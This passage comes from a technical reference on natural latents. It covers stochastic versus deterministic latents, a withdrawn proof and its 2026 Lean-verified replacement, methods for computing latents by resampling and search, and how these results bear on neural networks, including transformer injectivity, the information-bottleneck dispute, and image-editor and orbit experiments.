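The choice of observables matters as much as the rounding. For example, a cruder latent is whether the chance of a six is above one sixth. If every way of loading the die seems equally likely at first, this latent has 0.97 bits of uncertainty. By the bound on mediators and redunds, any exact mediator over two observables leaves uncertainty about this latent of at most the sum of the observables' redundancy errors.

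If the observables are 1,000 single rolls, strong redundancy fails badly because one roll reveals almost nothing about the answer. Weak redundancy nearly holds, but the proof then goes through the rolls one at a time and adds an error for each.

| Observables | Redundancy error (bits) | Uncertainty the bound allows (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 rolls, strong redundancy | 0.91 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 rolls, weak redundancy | 0.07 | 74 |
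| Two halves of 500 rolls | 0.10 | 0.21 |

The first two bounds are useless because they exceed the 0.97 bits of uncertainty that someone has without any information. Only the division into halves gives a useful bound, and *Calculating natural latents via resampling* recommends dividing into two or three chunks.

### Stochastic and deterministic natural latents

Instead of rounding the chance of a six, one can keep all its digits and use the looser redundancy conditions from earlier work. A latent is a *stochastic natural latent* if these three quantities are small:

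I(X1;X2|Λ), I(Λ;X1|X2) and I(Λ;X2|X1)

The exact chance of a six is an exact mediator, so the first quantity is zero. The other two are half a bit each, as they were for Carol's two batches of coin flips. The digits of the chance that can't be learned from either half add nothing to these quantities. A *deterministic natural latent* has to meet the strict redundancy condition instead, so those digits do add to its error.

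A reader of the 2025 post *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (∃ means "there exists") suggested the example of a room's temperature, which affects whether the mirror fogs and whether someone in the room has goose pimples. If you know the temperature, you learn nothing more about the skin by looking at the mirror. Once you've seen the mirror, looking at the skin adds almost nothing to what you know about the temperature. You can't work out the exact temperature from either, so the temperature is a stochastic natural latent. The deterministic version is roughly whether the temperature is in the range that fogs the mirror. Another reader noticed that the example works only if the mirror and the skin change at about the same temperature.

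In both examples, throwing away detail turns a stochastic latent into a deterministic one. *$500 Bounty Problem*, an April 2025 post, offered a prize for settling whether this is always possible. In a comment on the post, a reader did it for a biased coin by keeping the first bit of the latent and dropping the later ones, which are mostly random.

Wentworth and Lorell wanted a general proof because the deterministic version gives cleaner guarantees about translation, while the stochastic version is easier to test for in data. One can test for the stochastic version by looking for three variables such that any one of them makes the other two nearly independent.

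### A proof that failed

In August 2025, they announced that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists with errors of at most ε, a deterministic one exists with errors of at most about 9ε. The argument in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* had three steps:

1. Replace Λ with a new latent Λ′, drawn at random from the distribution of Λ given X2 alone.
2. Improve Λ′ until no error can fall without another rising.
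3. Merge any values of the resulting latent that lead to the same predictions about X2. The merged latent is a function of X2.

They had discovered the second step while mistakenly believing they had proved that one redundancy error could be set to zero without any tradeoff. The published version relied instead on a lemma from *Resampling Conserves Redundancy Approximately*. By construction, X1 adds no information about Λ′ given X2. According to the lemma, X2 also adds little given X1 if the original latent nearly satisfied both redundancy conditions.

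Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found the mistake in the lemma's proof. The proof dropped the higher terms of a series because they would supposedly vanish, but in the construction it used, all the terms shrink in proportion. Gillen and Harwood first found a distribution in which the new error was more than ten times the larger of the two original errors, and then one in which the ratio grows without limit, so the lemma in that form is false for any constant factor.

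Wentworth and Lorell thought it more than 80% likely that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory. They proved a weaker substitute, that redrawing the latent from one observable and then from the other produces a Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original distribution no greater than the sum of the divergences each redraw would produce alone. This didn't restore the theorem, and they withdrew the claim in the post that introduced their September 2025 paper. The theorem still looked plausible. A week of searching for counterexamples found no case where the best deterministic latent had more than twice the error of the best stochastic one.

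### The proof of August 2026

Lorell published a new proof a year after the first, in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*. For any two observables with finitely many values and any latent Λ, some function Γ of the observables satisfies

I(X1;X2|Γ) + H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2) ≤ C × [I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1)]

where C is the same for every distribution. The proof gives C = 1771.

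Lorell spent about a month working with large language models to produce the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. He declined to write it out in prose, calling it unfit for "even impolite human company". A Lean proof can still be misleading if the formal statement differs from what its author meant. A reader had independently written a formal version of the conjecture before the post appeared, and Lorell's proof also settled that version after small adjustments.

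By late August 2026, readers had reported Lean proofs that reduced C to 698 and then to 96. Based on numerical tests, Lorell had expected the true value to be about 1.838, but another reader reported that it is at least 1.948. Versions for more than two observables also exist, with bounds that depend on the number of observables.

At present, the theorem is of little practical use unless the stochastic errors are very small. For the exact chance of a six, they add up to one bit, so with C = 96 the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 96 bits, but rounding that chance in steps of six times the typical error gives a total of about 1.5 bits. If the stochastic errors added up to a ten-thousandth of a bit, the theorem would guarantee a total of less than a hundredth of a bit.

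The theorem bounds the sum of the errors. A stronger version that one reader wanted, in which Γ has no more mediation error than Λ and only the redundancy errors may grow, is false. The counterexample, which the AI model Claude Opus 5 produced for another reader, uses the two bits that agree 90% of the time. Λ reveals X1 with probability 1% and is otherwise blank. Its mediation error is 0.526 bits, just below the 0.531 bits of a constant, and its redundancy errors total less than 0.005 bits. A constant Γ therefore has too much mediation error, and every other function of the two bits has redundancy errors totaling at least 0.47 bits, or about 100 times Λ's total. Making Λ blank more often raises this ratio without limit. The counterexample depends on allowing Γ no extra mediation error, because with even a slight allowance a constant Γ qualifies once Λ is blank often enough.

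### Mixtures of distributions

A second kind of approximation arises when two agents' predictions differ slightly. In the 2024 million-bit channel counterexample, this slight difference made their natural latents differ by a million bits.

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* also shows that some latents are more robust than others. Suppose both agents construct their latents by redrawing each end of the channel given the other. The latents still differ by about a million bits in how much they contain, and the agents disagree about which values will occur. But they mostly agree about what each value implies about the channel, differing by only about 100 bits on average. The post also considers avoiding the problem by defining natural latents over a single true distribution that both agents are trying to learn.

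A later theorem relates natural latents in a mixture to natural latents in its components. The motivating question was what makes the redness of a marker and the redness of a car the same thing. Suppose P is a weighted average of several distributions over the same observables, and the same rule generates the latent from the observables in all of them. If the latent is natural for every choice of weights, it is natural in every component. This is nearly trivial, because one choice of weights puts everything on a single component.

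A more ambitious version requires only that the errors be small at the current weights and not change, to first order, when the weights shift slightly. For redundancy, the conclusion holds even without the second requirement. The mixture's error is at least the weighted average of the components' errors, so a component with weight α has an error of at most ε/α. In the channel example, Alice's latent has an error of about a billionth of a bit, and she gives a broken channel a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. The bound for a broken channel is therefore about a million bits, which matches the latent's actual error in that case.

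For mediation, the more ambitious version fails. Suppose two screens always match in one component and always differ in the other. With equal weights, the screens are independent, so a constant is an exact natural latent. Changing the weights to 51% and 49% gives the constant a mediation error of 0.0003 bits, and the first-order change in that error is zero. Yet in either component alone, each screen determines the other, and the constant has a mediation error of one bit.

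The conclusion does hold if the latent stays exactly natural over a range of weights. With two components, mediation is equivalent to a set of quadratic equations in the weight, and a quadratic that is zero throughout a range is zero everywhere.

### Resampling every observable once

In the examples so far, someone already had a latent in mind and then checked it. *Calculating natural latents via resampling* describes a procedure that needs only the joint distribution of the observables:

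1. For each observable Xi, work out its distribution given all the others.
2. Draw a new value Xi′ from that distribution, using the original values of the others.
3. Take the full list of new values, X′ = (X1′, ..., Xn′), as the latent.

The result is a rule for generating X′ from X. With three batches of 500 rolls, one obtains X1′ by using the other 1,000 rolls to work out which biases are likely, drawing one at random, and simulating 500 rolls with it. One then repeats this for the other two batches, drawing a new bias each time. The new rolls preserve what the batches share, which is roughly the bias, but not the order in which particular numbers came up.

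Wentworth's earlier form of resampling redraws one variable at a time, many times over. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* gives the example of discarding a genome from a large collection and drawing a replacement based on the rest. The replacement matches the others wherever they all agree, and it carries a mutation found in 10% of them about 10% of the time. The newer procedure uses a single pass, so its errors are easier to bound.

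Two theorems justify the choice of X′. First, its mediation error can't be large if its strong redundancy error is small. Second, if some latent has mediation and redundancy errors of at most ε, the redundancy error of X′ is at most 16ε. These bounds use the looser form of redundancy, and the proof of the second needs at least three observables. The procedure can therefore show that a system has no good natural latent, which is hard to do by testing candidates one by one.

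The post tests the procedure on a hidden, normally distributed number with a standard deviation of 1, which 24 instruments measure with independent errors of standard deviation 0.5. The hidden number is an exact mediator, but a single measurement lacks 2.139 bits of the information that all 24 provide about it. X′ has a mediation error of 0.001 bits and a redundancy error of 2.131 bits, so it does about as well as the latent that generated the data. Since 2.131 divided by 16 is about 0.13, no latent over these 24 measurements can have both errors below 0.13 bits. Grouping the instruments into three sets of eight would reduce the hidden number's redundancy error to 0.78 bits.

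The calculation was manageable because the variables were normally distributed, so a 24-by-24 table of covariances describes them completely. In general, the joint distribution of n bits is a table with 2ⁿ entries, which is about 17 million for 24 bits and about 10³⁰ for 100 bits. A model that can sample one observable given the others avoids writing out the table, but the latent has as many parts as the data. Finding the latent's errors still requires estimating how much information large groups of variables share, and the number of samples needed can grow very quickly with group size.

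### Maximising the information about each observable

The second method treats the problem as a search. It takes the joint distribution and a limit on the latent's entropy. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* proposes the following steps:

1. Choose an entropy H(Λ).
2. Among functions of the observables with that entropy, find the one with the largest sum I(X1;Λ) + ... + I(Xn;Λ).
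3. Repeat for other entropies, and choose the best balance between the mediation and redundancy errors.

The second step works because, for any function of the observables,

mediation error = T + H(Λ) − Σ I(Xi;Λ)

sum of redundancy errors = n H(Λ) − Σ I(Xi;Λ)

Here T is the total dependence among the observables, which is the same for every latent. With the entropy fixed, each bit added to the sum reduces both errors by one bit. The sum counts information shared by several observables once for each of them, so the search favours latents that carry it.

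In the small art project, where the two pictures always agree on the green line and each has its own purple line, T is one bit. The presence of the green line has one bit of entropy and provides one bit about each picture, so the sum is two and both errors are zero. Alice's purple line also has one bit of entropy, but it provides one bit about Alice's picture and nothing about Bob's, so the sum is one and both errors are one bit.

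Each term in the sum involves the latent and only one observable, so according to the post, this search should be easier than working with the two conditions directly. There are still far too many functions to try them all. The eight possible pairs of pictures can be grouped in 4,140 ways, and 16 possible pairs could be grouped in more than ten billion. A practical search therefore has to stop at a good candidate that may not be the best one. It also has to estimate each I(Xi;Λ) from samples, which is difficult when a single observable is large, such as a patch of an image.

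A search of this kind can fail even when a good natural latent exists, whereas a large error for X′ rules one out. But one of the writers of *Calculating natural latents via resampling*, replying to a reader's question about large language models, expected that people would rarely need to rule latents out. More often, people would find a candidate variable by any method and then check whether it met the two conditions over some choice of observables.

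## Applying the two results to a neural network

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. A network that classifies photographs starts with the brightness of every pixel. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies those numbers by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the total, such as replacing negative values with zero. The outputs, called activations, are the input to the next layer, and the last layer gives a probability for each possible label. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps to raise the probabilities of the correct labels. A language model works the same way, but its input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and its output is a probability for each possible next token.

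Listing a large network's billions of weights explains about as little as listing the molecules in a box of air. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth suggests that natural latents and the Telephone Theorem might apply to a network viewed as a low-level system with some high-level logic embedded in it. He adds that this leaves open how a network represents the structure of its environment.

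The observables can be parts of the network, such as neurons, layers or the activations at different token positions. A latent over these summarises the network's own calculation. The observables can also be parts of the data, such as two halves of a photograph, and the latent then describes something outside the network, such as the colour of a bike. Here the network takes Bob's place in the translation theorem, and the question is whether its activations determine Alice's latent. These two choices of observables can give different natural latents. For example, a network trained only to tell cats from dogs may discard the colour of the wall behind them. The colour is then a natural latent over patches of the photograph but not over the neurons of a late layer.

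### Layers as messages

To apply the Telephone Theorem, let the source be the target Y, which is what the network has to predict, and let the messages be the input X and the layers L1, L2, ..., LN:

Y → X → L1 → L2 → ... → LN

The target Y comes first, even though the network predicts it last. In a photograph of a cat, for example, the cat was there before the pixels, and the pixels are the network's only source of information about it. By the data-processing inequality, no layer can hold more information about Y than the layer before it, so a good predictor must keep that information all the way to its output.

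The network's loss determines how much it must have kept. The loss on one example is −log of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer, measured here in bits. No predictor that sees only X can have an average loss below H(Y|X), and none that sees only the last layer can go below H(Y|LN). The *excess loss* is the amount by which the network's average loss exceeds H(Y|X), so

I(X;Y) − I(LN;Y) = H(Y|LN) − H(Y|X) ≤ excess loss

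If the excess loss is 0.02 bits, all the layers together lose at most 0.02 bits of information about the target.

The constraint that the layers share is the posterior over the target. If the network predicts perfectly, one can calculate this posterior from any layer by running the remaining layers on its activations. The function fn in the constraint fn(Ln) = fn+1(Ln+1) is the part of the network after layer n. If a blurred photograph has a 90% chance of showing a cat, one can calculate that probability from the pixels, the tenth layer or the output. This result is correct, but it adds little to the fact that the network predicts well.

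Many networks also have *skip connections*, which carry activations past one or more layers and add them back in later. A blanket in *The Telephone Theorem* includes every edge that crosses the cut, so the message at a layer is that layer's output together with whatever the skip connections carry past it. Suppose layer 1 holds one bit about the target, layer 2 outputs a constant, and a skip connection takes the bit straight to layer 3. The message at layer 2 still includes the bit. If we counted only layer 2's output, the information would seem to vanish there and come back at layer 3, which the data-processing inequality forbids.

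Transformers, the networks behind most language models, consist of blocks that each add their output to a running total. Each token position has its own total, and later blocks can read from earlier positions. The complete message after a block is therefore the whole table of running totals, with one row per token. Neither the block's own output nor a single row is enough. When the model writes a long continuation, the message from the prompt is larger still, because each new token can use activations that every layer computed for the prompt.

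### A limit theorem and a hundred layers

The table shows how much information about the target would remain in a finite network if every layer lost the same fraction of what it received.

| Lost at each layer | Kept after 12 layers | Kept after 32 layers | Kept after 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 90% |
| 1% | 89% | 72% | 37% |
| 5% | 54% | 19% | 0.6% |

In an infinite chain, every row would end at zero. But GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, has 12 layers, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 32. A network that loses 1% of its remaining information at each layer still has more than a third of the original after 100 layers. Under the Telephone Theorem, that information would count as lost, like the speed of the rotating gear, although the network can still use it.

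For a real network, the loss provides a guarantee that doesn't need a limit. The information about the target that disappears between the input and layer n is

I(X;Y|Ln) = average of D(P(Y|X)‖P(Y|Ln))

The right-hand side is the average divergence between the posterior over the target given the input and the posterior given the layer. It can't exceed the excess loss. If the excess loss is 0.02 bits, the two posteriors diverge by at most 0.02 bits on average at every layer, however many layers the network has.

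### From prediction loss to natural latents

I(X;Y|Ln) is also the mediation error of Ln when the two observables are the input and the target. Each layer of a good predictor is therefore an approximate mediator, and a mediator determines any redund. The bound below is this reference's own deduction from these two facts. Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem about mediators and redunds but don't connect it to a network's loss.

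Write X1 for the input and X2 for the target, and let L be a complete message that the network computes from X1 and uses to predict X2. Since L comes from X1, it adds nothing to what X1 reveals about X2, so H(X2|X1) = H(X2|X1,L). Therefore

excess loss ≥ H(X2|L) − H(X2|X1) = I(X1;X2|L)

For any latent R over X1 and X2, the theorem then gives

H(R|L) ≤ excess loss + H(R|X1) + H(R|X2)

If the excess loss is 0.02 bits and each observable leaves at most 0.01 bits of uncertainty about R, then L leaves at most 0.04 bits. This bound holds for any redund R, and therefore for any natural latent of X1 and X2.

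A lemma in Wentworth and Lorell's appendix gives the same result. If a distribution Q fits a diagram exactly and D(P‖Q) is at most ε, then P fits the diagram to within ε. Let P be the true distribution of X1, L and X2, and let Q be the same except that X2 is drawn from the network's predictions. Q fits the diagram X1 → L → X2 exactly because the network predicts from L alone. Since D(P‖Q) is the excess loss, P fits the diagram to within that loss.

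Suppose a network takes Alice's picture from the small art project as input and predicts Bob's. Its best possible loss is one bit, because nothing in Alice's picture helps to predict the coin toss for Bob's purple line. If the network always assigns 99% probability to the right answer about the green line and 50% to the right answer about the purple line, its excess loss is 0.0145 bits, so its layers leave at most 0.0145 bits of uncertainty about the green line. A network that doesn't use Alice's picture has an excess loss of at least one bit, so the bound guarantees nothing about its layers.

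The guarantee covers only information that can be recovered from the target. If X2 is just the label "bike", the layers of an excellent classifier need not determine the bike's colour, because the colour can't be recovered from the label. If the network instead predicts one half of the photograph from the other, the colour is a redund and the bound applies to it.

Rich targets bring a different difficulty, because the losses on their parts add up. Suppose a language model reads one page and predicts the 500 tokens of the next with an excess loss of 0.01 bits per token. The total is 5 bits, which is too much to guarantee even that the activations reveal whether the text is in English or French. A coarser target would help, such as letting X2 be only the language of the second page. The model's probability for each language is then the sum of its probabilities for all continuations in that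 language. If the correct language always gets 99.9%, the excess loss is at most 0.0015 bits. But the theorem is hardly necessary in this case, because a model that predicts the language so well must have information about it.

Nobody knows the best possible loss on real text, so nobody can directly measure a model's excess over it. If a second model has a lower loss on the same text, the first model's excess is at least the difference between the two losses, but this gives no upper limit. Researchers can calculate the excess only for artificial data whose distribution they chose.

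A large excess loss doesn't prove that a layer lacks the latent, since later layers may use the information badly. The bound holds for any predictor that reads only L, so one can freeze the network, train a new output on L, and use the new output's loss in the bound if it is lower.

### Mutual information in deterministic networks

This analysis works well for information about the target but not for information about the input, because an ordinary network adds no noise. The mutual information between the input and a layer is typically infinite when the inputs are continuous, and usually as large as it can be when they come from a finite list. For example, if the input is one of 100,000 equally likely photographs, and no two of them produce exactly the same activations in a layer, that layer holds log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits about which photograph it was. The figure can be the same in every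 layer and for random weights, in which case it is no evidence of what the network has learned.

This problem was central to a dispute about the *information bottleneck* theory of deep learning. According to the theory, networks first fit their training data and then compress the information they hold about the input; this compression results from the random, diffusion-like steps of the training algorithm and makes the networks perform well on new data. *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe et al., 2019) found that none of these claims holds in general.

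Earlier researchers had sorted activations into bins to get a finite figure for the information. Saxe et al. found that the apparent compression depended mainly on the function each neuron applies to its total. One common choice, tanh, levels off at both ends, so it turns 3 into 0.995 and 4 into 0.999. These activations differ, but they fall into the same bin if the bins are 0.1 wide. As training pushes more totals towards the ends, the binned information drops even though the exact activations still distinguish the inputs. Functions that don't level off at both ends produced no compression phase.

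Goldfeld and colleagues, in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), explained that the bins had been measuring clustering. The binned estimate of mutual information falls as the activations for different inputs gather into clusters during training. The clustering is real, but those networks could not lose mutual information. They also found evidence that compression may not be what makes networks perform well on new data.

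Both results become trivial for a network that gives each input different activations. Under the Telephone Theorem, no step loses information, and the constraint that the layers share can be the entire input. In the bound from prediction loss, every complete message is an exact mediator whatever the loss, even if the weights are random, because it carries as much information about R as the input does.

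### Language models that keep the whole prompt

A function is *injective* if it never gives two inputs the same output. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that a decoder-only transformer, the usual kind of language model, is almost surely injective from prompts to the final activations at the last token. This holds even though some parts of a transformer are not injective on their own. Normalisation, for example, rescales a list of numbers and discards its overall size. The theorem assumes a maximum prompt length, smooth functions in the neurons and random initial weights from a continuous distribution. Under these assumptions, the model almost surely remains injective after any finite number of standard training steps.

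Nikolaou and colleagues take two prompts and treat the distance between their final activations as a function of the weights. Every part of the network is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that separate the two prompts. Random weights therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same final activations. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the probability that this happens for any pair is also zero. Training preserves the result because gradient descent can't map a region of weights with volume to one without.

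They also compared 100,000 prompts, or about five billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model or layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. Another search took the ten prompts with the closest activations and added every possible next token to each. This produced more than 343 billion pairs per model, again with no collisions. Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers a prompt by trying candidate tokens until the activations match. It reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without error. But it needs a layer's activations at every position, and they left open how to recover a prompt efficiently from the last position alone.

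Whether a transformer is invertible depends on which inputs are allowed. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that transformers are not invertible over arbitrary inputs. A search over all possible input vectors for one that reproduces a model's output may find a vector quite unlike the original. The paper accepts that language models are invertible over a restricted set of inputs, which is consistent with a theorem about token sequences.

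Injectivity also depends on numerical precision. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the theorem to every layer, but the theorem assumes exact real numbers. Computers store only a limited number of digits, so some long prompts must collide, meaning that they produce identical activations at the last position. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations per token in each layer. At 16 bits each, they can take at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ different values. The model has about 128,000 possible tokens, so each token of a prompt can carry about 17 bits, and there are more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible activations at the last position. Almost all prompts of that length are gibberish, so this is compatible with finding no collisions among ordinary texts.

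### Adding noise and limiting precision

Noise makes the information about the input finite. *Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures with Applications to Entropy Estimation* (2019) describes a network in which each hidden layer is

Ln = fn(Ln−1) + Zn

where Zn is independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. If the signal in one activation has a standard deviation of 1, the activation can carry at most 6.6 bits when σ is 0.01 and at most 3.3 bits when σ is 0.1. Differences much smaller than σ almost disappear. The two tanh activations, 0.995 and 0.999, are less than half of σ apart when σ is 0.01. If both were equally likely, someone who saw one noisy value could tell which it came from only about 58% of the time.

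According to *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), tanh networks with noise of about 0.01 perform much like ordinary ones and learn closely related representations. Noisy networks are therefore a reasonable substitute for studying information flow, and Goldfeld and colleagues found genuine compression in some of them. However, the mutual information still depends on how much noise the researcher adds, and it is hard to estimate when a layer has many neurons.

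The noise must also be part of the network's calculation. If one adds it only when measuring the activations, the measurements need not form a Markov chain, and information can seem to increase from one layer to the next. In the Llama-3.1-8B experiment, two prompts were only 0.001 apart in the first layer, but all pairs were at least 0.62 apart in the last. Measurement noise of 0.01 would hide the difference between those two prompts in the first layer but not in the last. Much of this change comes from the activations growing larger with depth. When von Strauss divided the distances by the average size of each layer's activations, the separation stayed roughly constant. The same amount of noise is therefore larger relative to the activations in early layers, so a fair comparison requires scaling the noise to each layer.

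Rounding a network's activations can make them identical for different inputs. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, von Strauss found no such collisions when he rounded activations to 8 bits, but 1,713 colliding pairs at 4 bits, mainly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues instead rounded the weights of several models to 4 bits and found no collisions. Rounding the weights changes the function that the network computes, but its activations can still take finely spaced values.

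Limiting the precision of a layer's activations can make the bound from prediction loss informative about training again. Suppose someone rounds the activations as coarsely as possible while keeping the excess loss at 0.02 bits. If the redundancy errors are 0.01 bits, the rounded activations leave at most 0.04 bits of uncertainty about the natural latent, even if they no longer identify the input. A layer with random weights has no such guarantee, because rounding may remove information about the target. The rounding would have to be very coarse, however, since 4,096 activations at 4 bits each can still hold up to 16,384 bits, far more than is likely needed to represent most natural latents.

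### Choosing parts inside a network

Looking for natural latents over the network itself requires choosing which of its parts are the observables. An ordinary network adds no randomness after training, so all the uncertainty comes from the inputs. The same network can therefore have different natural latents on news articles and on computer code.

Two layers are a poor choice of observables because any deterministic network, even an untrained one, has an exact natural latent over them. If L2 is a function of L1, then L2 is itself a natural latent over the pair, since either layer determines it and knowing it leaves nothing about L2 to predict. With three successive layers, an exact natural latent exists only if the third layer determines the second, which means that the last step loses no information.

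Individual neurons within a layer have the opposite problem. One neuron rarely determines anything of interest, just as one roll reveals little about a die, so strong redundancy fails. Larger groups work better, but they can determine too much. Without noise, the activations vary only with the input, so if each half of a layer's neurons identifies the input, the whole input is an exact natural latent over the two halves.

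Noise in the neurons makes this split more informative. If 100 neurons in each half record the same quantity with independent errors, we can estimate the quantity from either half by averaging out the errors. A detail that only one neuron records is missing from the other half, so it fails the redundancy condition. Mediation can still fail, because all the neurons in a layer receive signals from the previous layer and may have much in common besides that quantity.

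Token positions are more like distant regions of a gas. When a language model reads a long article in French, its activations at the 200th and 900th tokens may each reveal the article's language and topic. But the model can also copy details directly from the earlier position to the later one, such as a name used to predict the next word. The two positions can therefore share information because it describes the whole article or because the model copied it.

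One way to prevent this is to run the model separately on two passages from the same article. Neither set of activations can affect the other, and the fixed weights add no dependence, so anything the two sets share must come from the passages. An exact natural latent over the passages also mediates between the two sets of activations. If each set determines that latent, it is a natural latent over the activations too.

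## Experiments on neural networks

In their 2023 review, Lang and his co-authors worried that there had been no major empirical tests of the natural abstraction hypothesis almost two years after Wentworth announced his project to test it. Wentworth has reported two direct attempts, one before the review and one after, both with networks that generate images.

### Handwritten digits and the image editor

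Wentworth had hoped to have efficient algorithms for computing natural abstractions in simulated environments by mid-2022. According to *The Plan − 2022 Update*, he and Jeffery Andrade each tried to do this in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive, but it "basically did not work". Wentworth also tried to calculate abstractions that were "local" in a certain sense in a small generative network trained on MNIST, a standard set of pictures of handwritten digits, and reported that this worked quite well.

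The standard for success was low. Wentworth later described the aim as moving "any stuff in any natural way at all", so any natural-looking change to the picture would count. The experiment predated the concept of natural latents, so it did not test for mediation and redundancy in their later form.

The second attempt did use natural latents. In late 2023 and early 2024, Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months on an image editor built on a standard image-generating network. Users would edit a picture by changing natural latents inside the network. Other people had built similar tools, but Wentworth and Lorell hoped that natural latents would match human concepts better, so edits would feel like changing things in the scene. In principle, if a bike's colour is a natural latent over patches of the picture, changing it should recolour every patch without changing details the patches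 do not share.

This time the aim was to make specific changes, such as moving one person's head. Getting a theory to work in practice usually takes many rounds of trial and error, even when the theory is basically right. Wentworth and Lorell tried to skip most of this by choosing the easiest and crudest option at each step. They thought this would probably fail, but expected to learn from the failure. In *The Plan − 2024 Update*, Wentworth reports that the editor did not work very well and gave them little useful feedback. They now consider the project "a pretty major mistake".

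The failure is weak evidence against the theory because it has several possible explanations. The network may not organise pictures around natural latents, Wentworth and Lorell may have chosen the wrong parts of the network as observables, or their shortcuts may have found poor approximations to the right latents. Measuring the mediation and redundancy errors before editing would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but the post doesn't report those errors.

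A reader asked how this result fitted with the earlier success. Wentworth replied that the two experiments had succeeded to about the same degree, and that only the standard for success had risen. The same degree of success on a harder network would be progress, but this is hard to judge because he gave no common measure for comparing the experiments. In 2022 he had said that when theory advances quickly and practice slowly, the theory may be losing touch with reality, though he thought the gap was still too small to worry about much. Two years later, he said that applying the theory had been about as difficult as he expected.

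After the editor, Wentworth and Lorell spent several weeks trying to apply natural latents to fluid mechanics, but have had no notable results so far. Ideally, the method would automatically find the summaries of a fluid that matter at each scale, which people currently have to program by hand. At the end of 2024, they were working on another project with an image generator. *The Plan − 2025 Update* does not mention that project and describes a shift in their main focus from natural latents to finding the next major piece of the theory.

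### Tests and extensions by other researchers

PIRAMID, a research group that applies ideas from physics to interpretability, trained a network on artificial data whose hidden variables are known. The data points form clusters of very different sizes, and a tree of hidden variables, arranged like a biological taxonomy, generates the number that the network must predict for each point. Linear probes, which estimate a variable as a weighted sum, recovered the hidden variables better from the network's activations than from the raw input. The advantage was smaller for variables that covered larger branches of the tree, which fits the idea that coarse structure is already easy to see in the input.

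The activations can't hold more information about these variables than the input does, so the network had only made that information easier to extract with a weighted sum. Mutual information does not measure this change.

This experiment is not yet a test of natural latents, and PIRAMID lists the relation between the two kinds of variable as a question for future work. A variable near the top of the tree affects many data points, so any large group of them may be enough to determine it, much as two groups of 1,000 dogs give similar averages. This would be easier to check with artificial data than with photographs, because researchers know the distribution that the artificial data come from.

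*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theory to models of changing environments. It studies transducers, which are machines that have a hidden state, receive an action at each step, and respond with an output and a new state. Two transducers can make the same predictions with different states. For example, a machine that outputs 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on needs only two states but could be built with four, and merging those four in pairs produces the two-state machine. Cifuentes asks when all transducers that make nearly the same predictions can be simplified in this way to one common transducer, with only a small error at each step.

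The answer depends on the kind of transducer. In a *predictive* transducer, an observer can get all the information the state contains about the future from past actions and outputs. In a *linear* transducer, the state is a vector, and each step multiplies it by a matrix whose entries may be negative.

| Kind of transducer | Identical predictions | Nearly identical predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | A common machine may not exist | A common machine may not exist |
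| Predictive | A common smallest machine exists | It survives if predictions stay close after every possible history |
| Linear | A common smallest machine exists | It survives for small differences, if a finite-dimensional state is enough |

In the linear case, the error grows in proportion to the difference in predictions. The predictive case needs its condition because of a counterexample much like the million-bit channel that was a problem for Wentworth and Lorell's theory. Cifuentes constructs pairs of environments in which no event's probability differs by more than 2⁻ⁿ, yet simplifying one environment's smallest predictive machine to the other's always produces an error of at least one half. This happens because the two environments behave quite differently after a very rare history.

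These common machines need not correspond to natural latents. The state of the smallest predictive machine is a minimal sufficient statistic of the past for predicting the future, so it mediates between them. But it may not be recoverable from the future, just as the first of two bits that agree 90% of the time can't be recovered with certainty from the second.

Cifuentes reports no experiments. Earlier work found signs of predictive states inside transformers, but according to the paper, nobody has yet found a linear transducer in a modern network. If networks contain them, a linear map should be able to translate between the activations of models trained on similar data. Even then, the result about nearly identical predictions covers only the smallest linear machines, and a large network has room for much larger ones.

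Experiments on planetary orbits come closer to testing whether networks learn the concepts that scientists use. In 2022, Lemos and colleagues trained a network on thirty years of data about the Sun, planets and major moons, and extracted Newton's law of gravitation from it. However, they had built in the symmetries of space and Newton's second and third laws of motion. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues trained general-purpose networks, including transformers, on simulated orbits without these built-in assumptions. The networks predicted the orbits very accurately, but the force law extracted from a transformer's predictions made no physical sense.

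The second result is evidence against the broad idea that any good predictor will learn physicists' concepts, but it does not contradict the theorems. If the observables are two stretches of the same orbit, either one reveals the orbit's size and shape, so the natural latent must include these. A force law, however, is a relation between variables, and *The Plan − 2025 Update* lists such laws among the things natural latents do not yet explain. A more relevant test would be whether the network's activations determine the orbit's size and shape.

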